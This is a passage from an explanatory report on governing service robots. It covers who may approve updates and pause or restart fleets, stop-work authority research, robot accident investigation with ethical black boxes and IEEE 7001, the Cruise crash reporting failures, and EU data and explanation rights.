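No hospital will know these figures precisely, and there seem to be no published measurements of how long approval gates delay repairs to service robots. But the calculation shows that using a single waiting period for all updates is a mistake. The objection is correct for the braking repair but not for the lifts.

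A deployer can often avoid exposing patients to either the old fault or an untested update by stopping the robots, or keeping them out of the dangerous area, while it reviews the repair. Hospital porters can usually make the missed deliveries by hand for a day or two. This does not work if patients urgently need something that only the robots can do.

The hospital needs a faster route to approval for cases like that. The supplier could phone an on-call approver, who would have to answer within two hours. The contractor would install the repair on one robot, watch that robot at the lifts, and then update the other eleven. The full review would follow within the week. Returning to a version the hospital has already approved should need no new approval, provided that version has no known danger.

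The supplier should not be the only one to decide which updates are urgent, because it would be tempted to call every update a safety fix. Even an honest supplier may combine an urgent repair with convenience features, as software companies often do. The lease could require the supplier to send safety repairs separately, so that the hospital can install new braking software immediately and consult the porters later about changes to how the robots use the lifts.

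The approver's workload also matters. If a head of logistics who already runs the linen, post and stores has to approve forty updates a year, she will probably start approving them unread. Approval would then still delay updates but offer hardly any protection. The hospital would do better to require her approval only for the five or six updates that change how the robots move, record or communicate, so that she has time to examine them.

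## Authority to pause and to restart

An approver can examine a new route or software update before robots use it, but some dangers appear only once the robots are running. Somebody therefore needs the power to interrupt an approved service. A *pause* is a temporary stop that lasts until someone decides the service can safely continue. It can affect one robot for ten seconds or a whole fleet for a month.

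### From one robot to the whole fleet

The people, times and triggers in this table are suggestions for a typical deployer.

| What stops | Who should be able to act | How fast | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine (emergency stop) | The robot's own safety system; anyone beside it | Under a second for the robot | Somebody in the robot's path |
| One function, such as crossing roads unaided | Operator on shift; supplier | Minutes | Two misread traffic lights |
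| One site | Site manager; operator; safety officer | Minutes | A near miss, a fire alarm or an unusual crowd |
| One software version | Supplier; outcome owner, for her own robots | Hours | The same new fault at two sites |
| The whole fleet | Outcome owner or her deputy; safety officer; the city, if its permit allows | Within an hour | A serious injury with an unknown cause |
| The service, permanently | Outcome owner or top management | Weeks | A risk that nobody can reduce enough |

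An emergency stop halts one robot but leaves the same software running in all the others. Permanent withdrawal calls for a slower decision because customers lose a service and staff may lose their jobs. That decision can wait because a pause protects people in the meantime.

A sensible pause is the narrowest one that covers every likely cause. Starship's rerouting in Tallinn was enough if that junction was the only one that could confuse its robots. If any bright sign beside a traffic light could confuse them, the company needed to stop all its robots from judging signals by camera after dark. A supplier can pause a function like this only if its engineers have designed the robots to work without it.

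### Fast hazards and slow ones

A robot moving at 6 km/h covers about 1.7 metres a second. If a remote operator takes two seconds to notice a child and press a button, the robot travels more than three metres before it begins to brake. Giving the operator more authority would not shorten that distance, but a sensor on the robot that reacts in a tenth of a second would reduce it to 17 centimetres.

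*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI systems that act through physical machines, leaves fast hazards such as collisions and loss of balance to automatic protection on the robot. This protection has to keep working when the network or the supplier's server fails. The survey assigns decisions to people when they involve ambiguity, permission or ethical judgement and there is enough time to think.

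A person's authority to pause robots is most useful when a danger builds up over several events. No single robot can detect that three pedestrians complained this week, or that operators have had to help at one crossing twice as often as last month. The survey recommends that, for every condition it monitors, a company should specify in advance the assumption at stake, the signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who must respond.

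Besides pausing the robot, an operator might slow it down, make it plan a new route, keep it out of an area or take control herself. When control passes to her, the survey recommends telling her what the robot is doing, what hazard it has detected, what she can do and how much time she has left. The system should also record when control changed and whether she accepted it. Otherwise, the robot may wait for the operator while the operator assumes the robot is handling the problem.

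### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a robot isn't always safe. A two-legged robot that loses power may fall on somebody, and a delivery robot that halts halfway across a road may be hit by a car. Engineers use the term *minimum-risk condition* for the safest state a robot can reach in its situation.

| Situation | Danger of stopping at once | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot on a road crossing | Traffic reaches it | Clear the road, then wait away from the kerb ramp |
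| Hospital robot in front of a fire exit | People cannot get out | Move to a marked bay |
| Two-legged robot on a staircase | It falls | Reach a stable position before cutting power |
| Care robot lifting a patient | The patient hangs in the air or slips | Lower the patient slowly |

A fleet-wide pause can create the same problem many times over. When Coco's robots crowded the Chicago pavement, freezing every robot would have left the pavement blocked. A better command would have held any robots that had not yet left their station and sent the others away one at a time.

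But a robot that moves to a supposedly safer place can also hurt people. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision, and the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. After a collision, a robot should therefore stay still unless it can establish that nobody is underneath or against it, or a person who can see the scene tells it to move.

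The deployer knows which doors at its site are fire exits, so it has to mark safe waiting places before the service starts and test the pause command with robots in awkward positions. Staff authorized to use the command also need to know what it does, because a guard who expects every robot to stop immediately might step in front of one that is still driving to its bay.

### The test in "Who Can Say No?"

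Many people can ask for a system to be paused, but fewer can pause it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction central to its definition of control. The paper is mainly about the companies building the most powerful AI systems, but it applies the same questions to hospitals, factories and other organisations that use AI. One question is who inside the organisation can stop a system: "Not recommend stopping. Not request a delay. Not publish concerns. Stop it."

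On their account, a person in control can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop the system in time to change the outcome. That person must also answer for failing to act. A satisfactory answer to their question includes a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else can check, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested. If the organisation has neither used nor tested a stop, it should say so.

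Suppose a railway station leases fifteen cleaning robots, and only the supplier's control centre can pause them all at once. The station's duty manager can phone the centre or press the red stop button on each robot. One evening a football crowd fills the concourse, and she wants the robots out of it. Even if she could reach every button, pressing them would leave the robots standing in the crowd's way. She calls the supplier, where a support worker has to find a supervisor.

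| Part of the test | The station's answer now | An answer that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | "The supplier's support team" | The duty manager, by name, on each shift's rota |
| Date | None | In force since 1 March |
| Number | "The supplier responds quickly" | All robots in their bays within four minutes in five of six drills |
| Used or tested stop | Nobody has tried it | An observer from outside the station watched the last drill |

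The duty manager can only recommend a pause, even if she has an impressive title and a direct line to the supplier. The supplier may pass the test for its own company if one of its engineers can stop the fleet without asking anyone. That would protect the station against a software fault the engineer can see, but it wouldn't help with a crowd visible only to the duty manager.

The station needs a pause control that works for its own site, even when the connection to the supplier is down, while the supplier keeps the power to pause a faulty version everywhere. The supplier has reasons for keeping the station's control to itself. Its staff know how the robots behave when they stop, and every extra login gives a hacker or a prankster another way in. The supplier can address both concerns by designing a safe pause command and checking who sends it, without having to approve each pause.

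Rosenbacke and colleagues also want someone outside the organisation, whom it cannot dismiss, to have the power to order a stop. For delivery robots, a city could give an official this power through the permit. The power only helps if the official uses it when needed. In one of their examples, Switzerland's financial regulator had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

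The test is easy to apply, but the evidence for it is theory and analogy. The paper collects fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and acknowledges that they are "principles, not proof". Three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. The paper sensibly warns against treating the number of stops as a score. Many stops may mean that staff are vigilant or that the robots are badly prepared, so the reason for each stop is more informative than the total.

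### Do people use the power to stop?

Oil companies, mines and factories have long given workers *stop-work authority*, which allows them to halt a job they consider unsafe. In 2010, the RAD Group, a training consultancy, ran an anonymous online survey of more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries. In the results, published as *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011), 97% said their company had a policy allowing them to stop unsafe work, but employees reported intervening in only 39% of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw.

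When survey respondents were asked why they usually held back from intervening, 24.6% said the other person would become defensive or angry, and 19.8% said it would make no difference. Both fears had some basis. People reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%. They continued the unsafe behaviour about a fifth of the time, and later returned to it more than half the time.

These figures rely on people's memories of their own conduct, and the consultancy sells training in how to intervene. They also cover any intervention, including a quiet word with a colleague, so they don't measure how often workers formally stop a job. Drilling Contractor (2014) reports that, at a conference, the consultancy's Ron Ragain listed further pressures, including deference to authority, the bystander effect, and *unit bias*, the urge to finish a task once it has begun.

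Formal refusals can be much rarer. *Injury Profiles Associated with Artisanal and Small-Scale Gold Mining in Tarkwa, Ghana* reports that only 45 of 371 surveyed miners (12.1%) had ever refused to work because of safety concerns. Their reasons included weakened tunnel roofs and machines left unrepaired after several complaints. Small-scale miners often have little protection if they lose their jobs, so the figure probably reflects that insecurity more than how often they saw danger.

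Survey results from Norway's offshore workers are more favourable. *Risikonivå utviklingstrekk 2025*, a report by the country's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, includes a survey with 6,349 responses. Workers rated statements on a five-point scale, which Havtil converted so that 1 is always best and 5 worst.

| Statement | Mean |
|---|---|
| My colleagues stop me if I work unsafely | 1.56 |
| I am sometimes pressed to work in a way that threatens safety | 1.77 |
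| I find it uncomfortable to point out breaches of safety rules | 2.29 |
| In practice, production comes before safety | 2.42 |

Workers seem to trust their colleagues to step in, but some are still uncomfortable speaking up. The response rate was about 26%, and managers seem to have been more likely to respond than other workers, so the results may be too positive.

Fear of punishment can also keep people silent. The National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018) discusses a safety culture review from shortly before the 2010 Macondo blowout, which killed 11 workers on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Only 46.3% of participants felt they could report a risky situation they had caused without fear of reprisal. The question was about reporting rather than stopping work, but someone afraid to report a dropped tool will probably also hesitate to halt the drilling.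 The US Chemical Safety Board later recommended stop-work authority that would let workers go to the regulator if the company did not resolve the problem.

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), an Australian study, casts doubt on the idea that workers mainly need more courage or clearer permission to stop work. A researcher spent three months observing six repair crews, ten operators in all, at a water company. The crews stopped work often and without fuss. Operators working alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better tools, more people or more time. They saw this as the best way to get the job done, not as a safety decision.

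Checklists had much less effect. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when a job turned out to be beside a railway and needed a rail observer. The operator stopped without opening the checklist. Crews ignored items they thought no crew could satisfy, because handing the job over would only have passed the problem on. They also felt more pressure to continue when no replacement crew was available or when stopping would have left a hole open.

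Havinga and colleagues counted any unfinished job as a stop, including jobs that operators handed over because their shift was ending, so their high figure isn't comparable with the 39% in the consultancy's survey. They observed one company where supervisors expected jobs to come back. Still, their findings suggest that a hospital should arrange for porters to take over the robots' deliveries at short notice. Operators who know that the medicines will still arrive have less reason to keep a robot running when they have doubts about it.

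None of these studies involved robots or compared injury rates with and without stop-work authority. Some of the obstacles may be smaller for robot operators, because they are stopping a machine rather than a colleague who might take offence, though managers and waiting customers can still get angry. Operators may feel even more strongly that stopping work makes no difference if the supplier restarts the robots an hour later without finding the cause.

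### Many may stop, one may restart

US offshore oil and gas rules give more people the power to stop work than to restart it. According to the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, everyone on a facility may stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. The person in charge of the job must make sure that it stops in an orderly and safe way. Work can resume only when the one person with "ultimate work authority" decides that the danger is absent or has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

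A robot service could adopt a similar *asymmetric rule*, under which many people can pause the robots but only the outcome owner can restart them. The main reason is that a needless pause delays some deliveries, while a premature restart can injure somebody. The person who notices a danger may know little about its cause, and she shouldn't have to win an argument with an engineer before the robots stop. The owner has more time to get the facts and can see what is happening at other sites. The rule also prevents a shift supervisor from restarting the robots because customers are complaining.

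Under EU machinery law, releasing an emergency stop button may only make a restart possible, not restart the machine. Toyota lets any worker on its production lines pull a cord that stops the line, and Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasise that nobody may punish the worker for it.

The cost of a broad power to stop is that it will sometimes interrupt a safe service. If 30 people can pause a fleet and each has a 1% chance of doing so needlessly on a given day, the chance of at least one needless pause is

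1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%

A hospital that lost the use of its robots every fourth day would soon take the power to pause them away from most of those people. Some pauses may also be malicious, for instance if a visitor finds out how to stop the robots or a worker uses the button in a dispute over pay. Limiting how many robots each person can stop would help. A porter could pause the robots on her floor, while pausing the whole fleet could require a shift manager, the safety officer or the owner.

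Requiring the owner to approve every restart is a problem when she is absent. If a robot halts at 3 a.m. because a suitcase is in its way, an operator who can see that the suitcase has gone should be able to restart it without waking the owner, in this case the head of logistics. Her approval should be necessary only when a pause covers a function, a site, a version or a fleet. She needs a named deputy to give that approval on nights and holidays.

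The owner may also be too eager to restart, since she usually has delivery targets to meet. She should have to hear from the person who paused the robots and answer any objection in writing. Giving everyone a veto instead would make it too easy to keep the robots off indefinitely. If somebody outside the company ordered the pause, they should also have to agree to end it. Under the US rules for offshore wind and other renewable energy, for example, a regulator that suspends activities because of an imminent threat of serious harm may require a site-specific study before they resume, according to the eCFR.

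*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* allows a system to resume only after someone has resolved the problem and the system has renewed authority to operate. Before restarting a fleet, the owner should be able to state what caused the incident or, if the cause is still unknown, how the robots will avoid a repeat. The owner can then restart in stages, perhaps starting with two robots in daylight.

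Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that an outside supervisor's emergency stop should be short unless an independent body extends it. This is reasonable for an outsider's stop, since the company needs protection against being halted indefinitely. But if an operator's pause expired automatically, the robots could start moving again while staff were still looking for the fault. A deadline for the owner's decision seems safer. She might have 24 hours to restart the robots or explain the delay, and they would stay parked until she restarted them.

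### When a pause is worth its cost

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, and pausing the fleet would cost 4,000 euros a day in lost income and replacement couriers. The company values preventing another such injury at 1,000,000 euros, including medical care, lost earnings and suffering. If *r* is the amount by which a pause reduces the daily chance of another injury, the pause is worthwhile when

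r × 1,000,000 > 4,000, so r > 0.4%

| Reduction in the daily chance of injury | Expected harm avoided per day | Cost of the pause per day | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4,000 | Keep running |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 4,000 | Either |
| 1% | 10,000 | 4,000 | Pause |

The value of a pause depends on how much it reduces the daily chance of injury. If the robots have a 0.6% daily chance of injuring somebody and the bicycle couriers who replace them have a 0.3% chance, the pause reduces the chance by only 0.3 percentage points and isn't worth its cost. A narrower pause costs less, so a smaller reduction can justify it. If closing one junction costs 200 euros a day, the closure is worthwhile once it reduces the daily chance of injury by more than 0.02 percentage points.

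Right after a first incident, nobody knows the daily chance. The owner may think that it was probably a freak event, with a 0.05% chance of happening again on any day, but suspect a 20% likelihood that a software fault has raised the chance to 3%. The average is

0.8 × 0.05% + 0.2 × 3% = 0.64%

She should therefore pause the robots if doing so removes the whole risk, even though the most likely explanation is harmless. With these figures, a 12% chance of a software fault would be enough to justify pausing.

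A pause also gives engineers time to find out which explanation is right. If they rule out the fault after two days, the company has spent 8,000 euros and can restart with good reason. If the company keeps the robots running and the fault is real, somebody might be injured before the engineers find it. This is a reason to pause early, but not to pause for long. If nobody investigates, the owner will face the same decision a week later, having spent 28,000 euros.

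A period without recorded harm is a poor substitute for an investigation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that such a period may result from limited use, careful operators, missing reports or luck. Even with perfect reporting, 30 days without an injury are compatible with a daily injury risk of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the risk is below 0.4% would take about 750 injury-free days.

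Companies would do well to agree on these thresholds before an accident, when nobody is under pressure to restart. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. A robot company could decide to pause unaided crossings throughout the city after two red-light crossings in a month.

Weighing harm against delivery earnings works badly for rights. Suppose robots block kerb ramps 40 times a day and the company values each obstruction at 50 euros, or 2,000 euros a day in total. If the deliveries earn more than that, the calculation favours letting the robots continue. But the 50 euros is a guess with nothing like medical bills to support it, and the total hides whether the same few wheelchair users find their way home blocked every evening. Under this method, the company could also justify blocking the ramps simply by earning more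 from its deliveries.

A pause for rights harms therefore needs a different trigger, one that doesn't require the deployer to calculate what the interruption costs. The deployer could stop robots from waiting at a ramp after the first confirmed obstruction, or switch off recording as soon as it learns that a robot has filmed inside a patient's room. Where it applies, the EU AI Act's duty to suspend use also covers risks to fundamental rights. Most such pauses can be narrow, since a robot barred from waiting on ramps can still deliver meals.

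## Authority to obtain and give explanations

An owner who has paused her robots needs to find out what went wrong before she restarts them. Other people may want to know too, such as someone the robot hurt or a regulator. Explanation authority therefore combines the power to obtain the facts from the robot, the operator and the supplier with the power to disclose them to people entitled to know.

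Companies often give the authority to obtain explanations and the authority to give them to different people. An engineer may be able to open every log but not be allowed to talk to outsiders, while a press officer may talk to anyone but know only what the engineers have told him. An injured visitor will then learn little by phoning either of them.

The owner needs both powers, though she should not tell everyone the same things. The table suggests a starting point.

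| Recipient | What the owner should disclose | What she may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Injured person | What the robot did, what it recorded of her, why it was there, and how to make a claim | Images of other people |
| Regulator | Raw logs, software version, test results and similar earlier events | Nothing relevant, though the regulator may have to keep it confidential |
| Public | The cause, if known, and what has changed | Names and source code |

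### Explaining the robot and justifying the decision

Someone who asks why a robot entered the road may want to know the cause or the justification. The cause might be that the software classified a red light as green, which anyone with the logs and enough skill could establish. The justification covers why somebody let robots use that crossing after dark, which dangers they knew about, and why they thought the precautions were good enough.

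Accountability requires the outcome owner to justify her conduct, so a technical account of the robot isn't enough. Only she can give that justification, because she had the authority to decide otherwise. The supplier can describe its tests, and an investigator can find her reasons in a file, but neither can defend her decision or promise to change it.

After the Tallinn accident, Starship gave a cause, but outsiders cannot check it without the telemetry that Starship holds. The published accounts contain no justification for using that crossing at night. A detailed explanation of the cause can distract people from the lack of a justification, but it can also make the need for a justification more urgent. For example, if the logs showed that robots had misread the same light eleven times before, the owner would have much more to justify.

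### How to investigate a robot accident

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) adapts the methods of air accident investigators to robots that work among people. Investigators using its process try to determine what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

Much of the evidence would come from an *ethical black box*, a recorder modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, they would expect it to record:

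- camera images, sound and other sensor readings;
- the movements the software ordered and the positions of the joints;
- what the robot said and showed on its screen;
- its battery level, network connection and location;
- the main decisions its AI made.

A robot's recorder has limited storage, so it overwrites the oldest data. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's recorder may keep only 30 seconds. A delivery robot that stored one 50-kilobyte image a second would produce about 4.3 gigabytes a day and fill a 32-gigabyte card in about a week. If a wheelchair user complained two weeks after the robot blocked a ramp, the images would already have been overwritten. Whoever receives complaints therefore needs the power to save a robot's records immediately.

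The investigation has four stages: gathering information, analysing the facts, drawing conclusions and, if necessary, making changes. For the second stage, the paper uses *why-because analysis*, in which investigators draw a graph that leads from the accident back to its causes. They test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The graph can also include *unevents*, things that should have happened but did not.

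The paper applies this to a fictional accident. Rose, an elderly woman, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. A neighbour finds her on the floor some time later. Her care robot should have raised the alarm, but a paramedic sees it moving about aimlessly. Investigators interview Rose, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the housing complex. They learn that the cleaner regularly wipes the robot with disinfectant. The recorder shows that the robot's camera data were faulty and that it had repeatedly lost its connection to the hub that links the devices in Rose's home.

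In the graph, Rose's fall and the missing alarm are separate accidents. The robot did not cause the fall. The alarm failed for several reasons, including the disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors. But undamaged sensors would not have helped that day, because the robot couldn't have sent an alarm without the hub. The investigators still advise the cleaner to stop using disinfectant on the robot, which is sensible because the damage might matter next time.

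The robot had also asked aloud several times for help with its connection. Rose, the only person there to hear it, probably did not understand the problem. The investigators recommend that the robot send such messages to a maintenance engineer over a mobile network.

### Who should investigate

Winfield and colleagues propose an investigation team with an independent lead investigator, independent experts on robots and on how people interact with them, a senior manager from the site, and one of the manufacturer's engineers. The engineer can supply and interpret the logs, but her employer may be at fault, which is a good reason for someone else to lead. Police on some American campuses instead had instructions to let the manufacturer, Starship, "lead".

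In 2020 there was no robot equivalent of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The paper suggests reporting a care-home accident to the care regulator or the workplace safety regulator, although it was doubtful that either had the necessary expertise. Otherwise, Rose's family would have depended on the manufacturer's goodwill. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) shows that this problem persists for AI systems generally, because investigators without full access to a system often depend on its provider to hand over evidence voluntarily.

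Aviation usually separates safety investigations from proceedings about blame, so that people will speak openly. A robot deployer could do the same by keeping what staff tell the investigators out of disciplinary hearings. Anyone injured by the robot should still get an explanation, and needs the facts to make a claim.

### What the staged accidents showed

The researchers then tested the process with volunteers and real robots. They began online because of the pandemic. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021), participants played witnesses who find Rose on the floor and later describe what they saw. The staged accidents came later.

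| Date | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (pilot) | Care robot fails to raise the alarm | Investigators correctly identified the robot's part |
| July 2022 | The same, with new volunteers | Investigators correctly identified the robot's part |
| June 2023 | A girl becomes distressed by her robotic dog | Investigators found why the robot misbehaved |
| February 2024 | A warehouse worker falls while wearing an exoskeleton | High confidence about the fall, low confidence about an earlier scuffle |

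*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) explains that the investigators in the pilot had no prior knowledge of the accident. They combined the recorder's data with testimony that was not always reliable. According to RoboTIPS (2025), the project's own record, the toy trial staged only the investigation, to avoid simulating psychological harm to a child. In the trial's scenario, a software virus had changed the toy dog's behaviour.

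The exoskeleton trial is the most informative, because part of the evidence was missing. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a worker, Paul, who scuffles with a colleague and later drops a box on his own face. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed his colleague. But because of a fault that day, the recorder captured no data from the muscle sensors, so the investigators could not be sure.

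When Paul fell, every reading dropped to zero. The investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power; the organisers had disconnected it. The zeros could also have meant that the recorder had failed, so the team recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working. The investigators found the muscle-sensor and control data hard to understand and wanted software to replay them. They thought they should have looked at the data before interviewing witnesses, but warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened.

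These trials show that a recorder and a few interviews can be enough to reconstruct a simple accident, but they are weak evidence about real disputes. The project team designed both the recorder and the accidents, and one of the 2020 paper's authors led the exoskeleton investigation. No supplier refused to hand over its logs or faced a lawsuit. The 2020 plan included an accident with a self-driving vehicle, but the third scenario used the exoskeleton instead.

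*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out the project's draft standard for the recorder. The draft requires each recorder to store the name and contact details of a "responsible person", but does not specify which sense of "responsible" it means. The operator's name, the sensor readings and the robot's reasons for its decisions are all optional, so a robot could meet the draft while recording little more than the time. A buyer should specify which optional fields she needs.

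### Levels of transparency in IEEE 7001

A cleaner and an accident investigator need different information from the same robot. The transparency standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), IEEE 7001, takes this into account. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 to 5. The table shows two of these scales.

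| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive manual or simulation | A timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes the robot's main decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
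| 5 | Not defined | Tools to visualise the log |

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one audience, so buyers learn almost nothing from a claim of compliance. They should ask which level the system reaches for each of the five audiences.

In the paper's example, a fictional manufacturer plans a cleaning robot for hospitals. It chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and for the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It decides not to log the reasons for the robot's decisions because the robot has only a few behaviours and does not learn. This seems reasonable, and the standard's main benefit may be requiring the manufacturer to write down why it left something out.

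The scheme does less for an injured bystander. She belongs to the general public, and the levels the paper describes for that group concern recognising that a machine is a robot and knowing what data it collects. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment that applied the published standard, IEEE 7001-2021, to users and bystanders by having the robot give more information, supported by gestures and signs. This may help someone who meets a working robot, but a patient knocked over by a cleaning robot wants to know what went wrong. The owner should treat injured people as a separate audience.

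### The Cruise crash

The driverless Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 had several cameras, and Cruise had many engineers who could interpret the footage, so obtaining the facts was not the main problem.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed their report with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators. The lawyers found that by the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. The company planned to show a 45-second video with nine panels and let the "video speak for itself", assuming that officials would notice the dragging and ask about it.

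| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them |
|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video and, according to employees, a full discussion of the dragging |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A spoken summary and a written report, both without the dragging; a copy of the full video later that day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | No spoken mention of the dragging; the two sides dispute which video it saw |
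| California Public Utilities Commission | An offer to show the full video, which employees say it declined |
| News media | A video that ended just before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian |

In three of the meetings, internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. Meanwhile, the company's leaders were intent on correcting news reports that their car had caused the accident. They correctly said that a human driver had hit the pedestrian first, but they left out what the robotaxi did next.

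According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some Cruise employees knew that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian but did not tell the colleagues who had to explain the crash to regulators. Those colleagues learned of it "on the fly" while watching the video of the crash with officials.

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that the company then paused its driverless service everywhere and that its chief executive and other senior executives resigned. KSFO, a San Francisco radio station, reported that NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving out details of the crash.

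Cruise then faced a criminal charge over its crash reports to NHTSA, whose rules required a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise's first report omitted the dragging, and its ten-day report did not correct the omission. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors will drop the charge if Cruise meets its obligations for three years, including running a safety compliance programme.

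Ten months earlier, the law firm had found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The lawyers worked for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and had not interviewed any regulators. Cruise's later admission is stronger evidence about the written report, but it does not prove that everyone in the meetings meant to hide something.

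The company had a legal duty to report the crash fully, but no single employee seems to have been responsible for making sure that every regulator heard about the dragging. Each of the 100 could assume that the video would show it or a colleague would mention it. A robot deployer can avoid this by naming one person to brief officials and listing the facts she must state in words: who was hurt, each time the robot touched them, and what it did afterwards. Someone who has seen the data should check her account, and she should send officials a written correction of any mistake.

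Robotaxis are heavier and faster than most service robots, and regulators watch them more closely. American robotaxi companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and a state can suspend their permits. A pavement robot may have only a city permit, and a hospital robot may have none. If a supplier left part of an accident out of its account, there might therefore be no regulator with both the power and the expertise to notice. Hospital staff may see what happened, but the logs may contain images of patients, which makes them harder to share.

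### European rights to data and explanations

EU law gives several people a right to part of the evidence, depending on their relationship to the robot.

The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers connected products, including robots that send data to their supplier. A user is anyone who owns, rents or leases the product. On request, the company holding the data must give the user the readily available data that the product has generated, free of charge. The user can also have the data sent to someone else, such as an independent investigator. Manufacturers must design products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can easily access their data.

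A hospital that leases supply robots could use this right to obtain their sensor and location data. If Bolt owned the robot in the Tallinn accident, Bolt could ask Starship for the robot's data, but the injured bus passengers could not. However, the Act's preamble excludes information that proprietary software has derived from the raw data. In an investigation, a supplier might therefore hand over the camera image of a traffic light but refuse to disclose that the robot had classified the light as green. A deployer should secure access to such classifications in its contract.

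Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The right applies when the deployer has based a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

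A patient whom a hospital robot ranked low in the emergency queue could request an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. This right would not cover a pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot, because Annex III does not list ordinary delivery. The right will probably have little practical effect before the rules for Annex III systems apply on 2 December 2027.

Someone outside the service has two other options. Under the GDPR, she can ask for a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, including footage in which she is identifiable. She can also sue under the 2024 Product Liability Directive if the robot is recent enough for it to apply. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

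### Trade secrets, privacy and lawsuits

Most explanations do not need the source code. An injured pedestrian, for example, mainly needs a timeline of what the robot detected and did. Suppliers reasonably worry that competitors could learn from their logs and software. The Data Act lets a supplier demand confidentiality and, in exceptional cases, refuse a request if disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. Where the secret itself matters, an independent person can examine it. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in a February 2025 case about automated credit scoring. It ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see.

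Bystanders' privacy is a more difficult objection, because a recorder that helps an injured person also films everyone else. The robot lawnmower examined in *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) stored more than 8.4 gigabytes of data, including camera images and a three-dimensional map of the property, and sent its location over the internet unencrypted. A deployer can limit the harm by overwriting footage after a few days unless someone reports an incident, and by keeping a record of who opens it. The fictional hospital manufacturer keeps all personal data out of its log. That would protect patients, but investigators might then be unable to tell whether the robot's camera could see a white cane.

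Companies can also use other people's privacy as an excuse to withhold video from an injured person. Blurring the other faces is usually enough to let her see what happened to her.

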